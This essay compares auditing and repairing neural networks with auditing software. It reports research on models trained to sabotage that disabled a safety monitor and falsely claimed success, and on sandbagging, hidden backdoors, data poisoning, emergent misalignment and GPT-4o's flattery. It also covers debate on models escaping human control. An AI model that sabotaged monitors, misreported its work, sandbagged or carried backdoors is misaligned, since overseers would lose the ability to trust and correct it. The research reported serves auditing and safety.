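In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it. Their test also included two models with no such training. When one of the three saboteurs had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the problem was solved.

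An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who does this job before Anthropic's real releases then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each of the others, though those also showed some warning signs.

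The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the incriminating conversations, but their scores were averaged with those of thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, so they didn't stand out. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He still missed some evidence, including a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors that one saboteur wrote when given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed."

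A test for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability, has a similar problem. If coaxing or further training suddenly improves a model's scores, the model may have been sandbagging. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that scores sometimes also rose for models that weren't sandbagging, so the test is prone to false alarms.

Three of the five models in the sabotage test had a hidden aim. If hidden aims are rare in practice, even a modest rate of false alarms becomes a burden. For example, if one model in 100 has a hidden aim, and an audit flags 90% of those models and 10% of the others, then 1,000 audits would flag nine models with a hidden aim and 99 without one.

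A model may not reliably show the flaw planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench before trying a new detection method. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The new method worked on all of them, but these were the models that showed their planted behaviour most clearly. The other six may have had little or no flaw to find, so an auditor who found nothing in them might have been right.

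### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject, much as a programmer compares two versions of a file. The researchers ran both models on random web text and subtracted one model's activations from the other's. Even on the first few words of unrelated text, the difference revealed the subject of the extra training. An agent with this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the model at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details.

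The traces mostly vanished when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the extra training. Real training is usually far more varied than the training needed to plant a behaviour, so this method may work less well on a natural flaw. An auditor also needs a copy of the model from before it had the flaw, which may not exist.

Researchers have had some success with flaws that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder to one such conversation. The explanations suggested that the model was already representing the user as a native Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model answering in Russian.

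The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language. They looked for such data and found it. Like Freund with the slow logins, they started from a symptom that anyone could see, and being able to inspect the system helped them find the cause.

The symptom was less clear in the sabotage test. While acting as a monitor, one of the two sound models gave a plainly false report, which nobody had trained it to do. The auditor could not find another clear example and could not tell whether the report was an isolated mistake or a sign of something worse.

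Nobody can calculate a success rate for finding natural flaws that cause no symptoms, because nobody knows how many exist. Studies of flaw lifetimes in Linux and OpenBSD have the same limitation.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

One kind of planted flaw puts a mathematical limit on what an audit can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. A dishonest company could add a backdoor so that a tiny change to any application, such as a different last digit in the amount, gets it approved.

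"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can add to any classifier a backdoor that nobody can feasibly discover by trying inputs. It also proves that, for certain training methods, the trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. Both proofs assume, as modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

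The second result is the important one for audits, but it covers only a few simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer. It leaves open whether a backdoor can be hidden as well in a large language model trained in the ordinary way. It also concerns a dishonest trainer, so it gives no reason to think that honest training produces undetectable flaws by accident.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender can disable an undetected backdoor by adding random noise to each input, provided the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

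A newer result limits what attackers can do if they can influence only a model's training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who labels some of these examples so that the model learns a secret rule for recognising trigger inputs. The backdoor works only if training can learn the rule from those labels, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this.

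The defender rarely has those examples. Kaneko assumes that somebody has already collected a representative set of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, perhaps after an attack. The result is about reconstructing the rule once people know the backdoor exists, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether anyone can detect a backdoor.

### Which part is the source code?

A neural network's weights correspond better to a compiled program than to source code. Anyone who has them can run the network and examine every step of the calculation, but nobody can read them.

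Training data is closer to source code in one respect, because people can read much of it and it causes what the network does. Auditors who found the Oxford documents had more or less found the hidden aim. Other data doesn't reveal its effect to a reader. The work on readable traces included a model that acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. None of the lists mentioned cats, but the difference in activations revealed the word "cat".

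The training program is ordinary source code that people can review like any other. But the same program can produce a sound model from one set of data and one with a planted flaw from another. Training also depends on random numbers, and in the second theorem the dishonest trainer tampers only with these, so reading both the data and the training program would reveal nothing wrong.

Together, the data, the program and the random numbers determine the weights, much as source code and a compiler determine a compiled program. In principle, an auditor could therefore check that a network came from its stated inputs, as Debian does for its packages. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a trainer could prove this without the customer repeating the training. The proof would take the trainer considerably more work than the training itself, and the random numbers would have to come from a source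 the trainer can't control.

Such a check would close the gap that Thompson's compiler exploited. Somebody could then read an ordinary program's source to learn what it does, but an auditor who knew exactly how a network's weights came about would still have to test the model to find out what it had learned.

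## Whether the contrast with neural networks is overstated

Audits of programs and audits of networks both miss many faults. If readable code has an advantage, it may be clearer in what people can do about a fault once they notice it. Some people doubt that the advantage is large, because most programs are unreadable to the people who depend on them. Others argue that engineers can change a network without reading it.

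### Programs their users cannot read

Ghormley, Amon and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, warned in *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) that the American government does vital work with "largely inscrutable" software. An agency that buys a program often gets only the compiled version, but it may want to know whether the program contains a backdoor, or when it might turn on a microphone. Specialists can reverse-engineer a few important programs, but there are far too few of them to do the rest. Tests can confirm that a program does what its makers expected, but they can't rule out other behaviour unless they cover every possible state.

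Having the source code doesn't always help either. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. Its developers carefully reviewed the design and the source code and still could not explain the overdoses. In 1986 their technical support supervisor wrote that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the damage. More patients died before the developers understood what the program was doing.

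The Sandia argument also implies that programs, like networks, can produce a very different output after a tiny change to the input. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes this as a surprising feature of networks, but `store_name` without its length check behaves the same way. It handles a name of 64 characters correctly and overwrites memory at 65.

But even if nobody has audited a program, its vendor usually has the source code, and a programmer with that code can look for every place where it uses the microphone. The owner of a network has no such text, and the National Academies committee concluded that a human auditor can't judge whether a model is safe by looking at its code. The Sandia argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that people have secured their programs, but a weak reason to think that networks are just as easy to secure.

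### Changing weights without reading them

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that AI models are easier to control than human brains. Parents and teachers can only reward, punish and set an example, they argued, while engineers can see every weight in a network and calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want. Engineers can also reset a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

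The toy network that checks the length of a name shows how such a calculation works. Suppose a new version of the program has room for only 60 characters. In C, a programmer replaces 64 with 60. With the grid, an engineer can start from one example that it gets wrong, such as a name of 62 characters, which it accepts and should now refuse. The engineer calculates how fast the grid's total for that name would rise as each of the ten numbers increased. The total rises 1.12 times as fast as the second number in the first row, for instance. The engineer then moves every number by 0.02 times its own rate, so that −0.42 becomes −0.42 + 0.02 × 1.12, or about −0.398. The new grid is:

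```
 1.324   -0.398    1.128
-0.879    0.935   -0.732
 0.586    0.170    0.500
```

The number subtracted at the end falls from 0.45 to 0.43. The grid now rejects every name longer than 60 characters and accepts the rest.

All ten numbers changed, and the engineer didn't need to know what any of them did. Someone who could only try inputs and read outputs would have had to nudge each number separately and test the result, which would take ten trials here and billions for a large model. Ordinary programming has no close equivalent to this advantage.

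However, the limit of exactly 60 was partly luck. If the engineer had moved each number by 0.015 times its rate, the limit would have been 61. The example would still have come out right, and only testing a 61-character name would have revealed the mistake.

In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Nate Soares objected that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them. Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the argument, which was about optimisation and had almost nothing to do with interpreting a network. Access to a system's weights helps engineers steer it even if they have no idea how it works.

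Both are right, but Pope's point is about making a change, and security also requires knowing what else changed. The calculation only improves behaviour on the examples somebody thought to include, and many different networks would handle those examples correctly.

Pope and Belrose went further and argued that training would tend to dismantle a secret harmful plan, because the parts of the network that support it could do something more useful. The toy grid suggests why this may fail. The first row's result is zero for names of 32 characters or fewer, so training on such names alone would leave all three numbers in that row unchanged. Most behaviours in a large model share weights, so further training will probably disturb a dormant behaviour but may not remove it.

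In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes suggested dropping the terms "white box" and "black box" because different fields mean different things by them. He proposed two facts that both sides could accept. Engineers can inspect and adjust every weight of a language model, which nobody can do with a brain. But satisfactorily explaining why a model reliably answers "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades, whereas the people who write Linux can often explain its behaviour in minutes.

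"Decades" now looks too pessimistic for some questions, since researchers have already traced Claude's unprompted Russian replies to faulty training data. Byrnes's example also assumes that somebody has noticed the behaviour, but the oldest flaws in OpenBSD and OpenSSL lasted because nobody had noticed them.

### A missing check and a flattering chatbot

Ideally, someone repairing a program can find the cause, explain why it is wrong, change only that, check the change, and search for the same mistake elsewhere. The repair of Heartbleed went roughly like this. OpenAI had to repair a faulty model in the spring of 2025, and within a week it published two accounts of what had happened.

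On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

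A programmer could trace Heartbleed to one copying instruction and the missing check before it. OpenAI's first account of GPT‑4o's sycophancy, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have tipped the model towards flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Confirming it would require training and comparing models with different combinations of the changes (eight combinations for just three changes), and OpenAI reported no such comparison.

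OpenAI's explanation of why the changes were harmful is plausible. During training, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. People chose the signals and their relative importance, so this part of the system was readable. The fault resembled the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, where neither half looked dangerous alone. But an expert can prove that the two halves of the OpenBSD flaw combine to crash the machine, while OpenAI could only say that its changes had probably combined to produce flattery.

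Changing only the faulty part of OpenAI's model was harder still. The Heartbleed repair added a check on message length, and valid heartbeat messages worked as before. When OpenAI restored the old model, it also lost whatever the update had improved. Companies withdraw faulty versions of ordinary programs too, often as a first step, so the withdrawal doesn't show that OpenAI had no other option. But a programmer can usually then put back everything except the faulty lines. To do the same, OpenAI would have had to adjust the training and produce another model, whose other behaviour might also have changed.

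Neither project had tested for its fault before release. OpenSSL's ordinary tests never sent a heartbeat message with a false length. OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Afterwards, a programmer could read OpenSSL's new comparison and see that it covers all 65,536 lengths a message can claim. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, but these can cover only a sample of the conversations people might have.

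In both cases, people can search for the same mistake elsewhere, up to a point. Programmers can examine every instruction that copies data using a length supplied from outside the program, by hand or with a tool such as Coverity, though OpenSSL was still fixing a mistake of this kind in January 2026. OpenAI can check its other reward signals for a bias towards pleasing people, but it can't search the weights for the flattery mistake until somebody works out what that mistake looks like in the weights.

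Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a software outage. The comparison is fair, because OpenAI described its process, its decisions and its missing tests much as a software company would. Unlike OpenAI's account, however, a report on an outage can usually identify the line of code that caused it.

Comparing a missing length check with flattery, though, sets an easy problem for code against one that would be hard for any system. Ghormley and colleagues distinguish low-level flaws, such as misuse of memory, from flaws that break a rule specific to one application. Low-level flaws fall into known classes with known remedies, but each application-specific flaw may need its own expert and remedy. A fairer comparison with flattery might be a news site whose ranking program promotes inflammatory articles because it counts clicks.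 A programmer could quickly find the line that counts clicks and change its effect on the ranking. But choosing the right effect would take judgement and tests with real readers, as it did for OpenAI. Readable code would still make it easier to find the cause and confine the change.

### A feature that controls misbehaviour

OpenAI's research contains the best counterexample to the claim that nobody can locate a fault inside a network. Betley and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause.

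They found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. A model trained on wrong advice about cars, for example, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers then searched inside the models:

1. They gave the same 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after the bad training and described its activations with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features.
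2. They ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen and selected 1,000 candidates.
3. They made each candidate stronger or weaker and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.
4. They read the texts in which those ten were most active.

In the third step, called steering, an engineer adds a multiple of a feature's pattern to the model's activations or subtracts it. In the earlier example, the activations (2, 2, 5) contained feature 1, whose pattern is (1, 0, 2), at strength 2. Subtracting twice that pattern leaves (0, 2, 1), which is the pattern of feature 2.

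The most influential of the ten features was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate many characters from the text it first trained on. Bad advice is more likely to come from a villain, so training on bad advice strengthened the villain, who would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as bank robbery. After similar training, some of OpenAI's reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

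This covers more of the five steps than OpenAI completed in the flattery case. The researchers had located the problem and had a plausible reason for it, and they could change the feature and observe the result. They could also look for the same problem elsewhere. Among the models they examined, the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the sound ones. It also gave the kind of early warning a programmer would want, rising noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the usual tests still found no misbehaviour.

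The researchers also repaired a model without changing the feature directly. They took the version that had learned insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the rate to 0.5%.

Neither repair was complete. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Health advice had mostly suppressed the spread of misbehaviour beyond coding and had done less to correct the insecure coding itself. Steering also has a drawback, because the researchers allowed up to 10% of the steered model's answers to be incoherent.

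Wang and colleagues acknowledged that theirs was a fairly easy case. They knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that reliably produced it. They also had a copy of the model from just before a short period of training. An engineer repairing GPT-4o's flattery had the earlier model, but the changes were broader and nobody had prepared a test.

### Whether the repairs hold

Several groups tested this kind of repair in 2026. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model seemed repaired when they asked it the usual questions. They then asked the same questions but told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled its training on insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, at 0.41%.

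That is still very low, roughly ten of the 2,400 answers from three separately trained models, each of which answered eight questions 100 times. But the original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and a security specialist would worry about a fault that returns under conditions nobody tested.

Mixing good examples in with the bad ones hid the problem more effectively. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the Python instruction, the rate was 22.3%. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

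A preventive method called inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. An instruction added during training presents the bad behaviour as expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset of harmless-looking answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained without the instruction said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with it almost never did, but including the same instruction in a later conversation raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the Hitler persona, because it resembled the training instruction.

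Once a missing comparison in a C program has been added, the bug doesn't come back when a user mentions fish, but a neural network's misbehaviour can return in response to such a cue. Repairs to programs can still fail or do harm elsewhere. In 2006, a Linux developer fixed one bug and introduced another that lasted 19 years. But a reader of that change could see which line had been removed and work out what depended on it, whereas Dubiński and colleagues had to guess which cues might bring the misbehaviour back and then try them.

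Researchers also disagree about what they are repairing. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after very few good examples, mostly because of an accidental pattern in the lengths of the training answers. After the researchers removed that pattern, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. This doesn't refute the quick repair at OpenAI, which used other data, but it is a good reason to check for the same pattern there.

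Other results support the idea of a persona. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features like those in GPT-4o in four models that anyone can download. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for texts related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a related group of patterns in models before any harmful training. Its experiments also compared those patterns with random ones, which makes it less likely that any large disturbance would have had the same effect.

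These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, because researchers changed something inside the model and saw its behaviour change. They don't prove that the feature is the original fault. Switching off heartbeats in OpenSSL would also have stopped the Heartbleed leak, without adding the missing comparison to the code.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests instead that harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct, not merely strengthen a villainous one. If so, weakening the villain would treat only one symptom. The paper proposes testing this by training a model on harmful examples while forcing it to keep its characters apart, then checking whether it still becomes malicious. Programmers could establish what was wrong with Heartbleed by reading the source code, without such an experiment.

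### Naming a mistake, and proving its absence

Once programmers can name a mistake precisely, they can sometimes prevent the whole class. Google has done this with memory errors in Android, its phone operating system, by writing more of the new code in the language Rust. If a program in ordinary Rust tries to copy a 200-character name into a slot for 64, built-in checks stop it before it overwrites anything. Android had 223 memory flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 a year by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google (2025) reported that in 2025 they fell below 20% of all Android flaws for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Vander Stoep (2025), a Google engineer, estimated that the density of such flaws in Android's Rust code was about a thousandth of that in its C and C++ code. Other kinds of flaw remain, including most of those found in curl in 2026. But nobody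 has yet shown a comparable decline for a named kind of fault in neural networks, over years and in a widely used product.

Programmers can go further and prove that a program has a certain property. A proof covers every input, which testing can't do for a large program. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, explains why even this doesn't make software secure once and for all. A proof shows that certain properties hold in a particular model of the system, if certain assumptions are true. An attacker can look for a property nobody thought to prove or an assumption that fails on a real machine.

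The best example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Researchers wrote some 200,000 lines of proof for its roughly 8,700 lines of code. They proved, among other things, that one program could not read another's secrets, but the proof did not cover timing. Four years later, other researchers published Spectre, an attack on the way modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. The guesses slightly affect how long instructions take, and an attacker can work out secrets from the delays.

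Other failures come from a mistaken idea of what a program should do. In 2018 Google gave Android a tool for cropping pictures. Five years later researchers found that it only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left the data in the file, so people who had cropped a credit card number out of a photograph might have shared it anyway. A proof that the picture looked right on the screen would not have revealed this. Böhme concludes that people should assume any sufficiently large program contains flaws an attacker can use.

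So proof gives programs less certainty than some defenders of readable code might hope for, but it does give a precise list of what somebody has checked. When Spectre appeared, specialists could identify what the seL4 proof had left out. Someone can prove by algebra that the toy grid refuses every name over 60 characters, but people can't precisely define most of the properties they want in a large language model. "Don't flatter the user" is much harder to define than "don't copy more than 64 characters". A conventional program with the same job would have the same problem.

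### What would settle it

Few people on either side claim they can read a large network the way a programmer reads C, and few deny that engineers can change a network's behaviour. The remaining disagreements are narrower, and experiments could settle most of them.

People who think the contrast is overstated expect good training to remove a fault, while their opponents expect it to hide the fault from the tests. To test this, one team could repair a fault that nobody had planted, and another could spend several months looking for inputs that bring it back. The repair has worked if the repaired model misbehaves no more often than a similar model that never had the fault. The evidence so far, from the fish recipes and Python instructions, is against such repairs, but researchers created those faults on purpose.

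Researchers also disagree about whether a feature such as the toxic persona causes a model's malicious behavior or is just a convenient way to control it. To test this, they could block the feature in one copy of the model before the harmful training starts, and block random features in other copies for comparison. If only the first copy avoids becoming malicious, the feature is probably part of the cause. If that copy becomes malicious by another route, engineers have found a useful way to control the behavior but not the fault that produces it.

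It matters more whether understanding one fault helps prevent the next. Flattery would be a good test, because OpenAI has offered an explanation for it. If developers changed their reward signals accordingly, outsiders could measure flattery in several successive models, using questions the developers had never seen. A lasting decline without a rise in other faults would resemble Android's experience with memory errors. If each new model needed a separate repair, such explanations would be much less useful than identifying a specific mistake in code.

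The Sandia argument depends on how well AI can read compiled programs. Researchers could test this by giving the same AI system the source of some programs and only the compiled versions of others, all with known flaws, and comparing how many flaws it finds and correctly repairs in each group. If it does nearly as well without the source, owners of closed software will be able to audit what they have bought. The contrast with neural networks would then grow, because the unreadable programs that now make networks look less exceptional would become readable in practice.

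Pope and Soares disagree about whether people can safely rely on a method of control that they don't understand, and this is harder to test. Pope expects optimisation to keep working as models improve. Soares expects it to fail when a model becomes capable enough to escape human control and has a real opportunity to do so. Observing what such a model does with that opportunity would settle the disagreement. However, Soares doubts that researchers could stage a convincing imitation of the opportunity, and thinks that people might not get a second attempt if the real one went badly.
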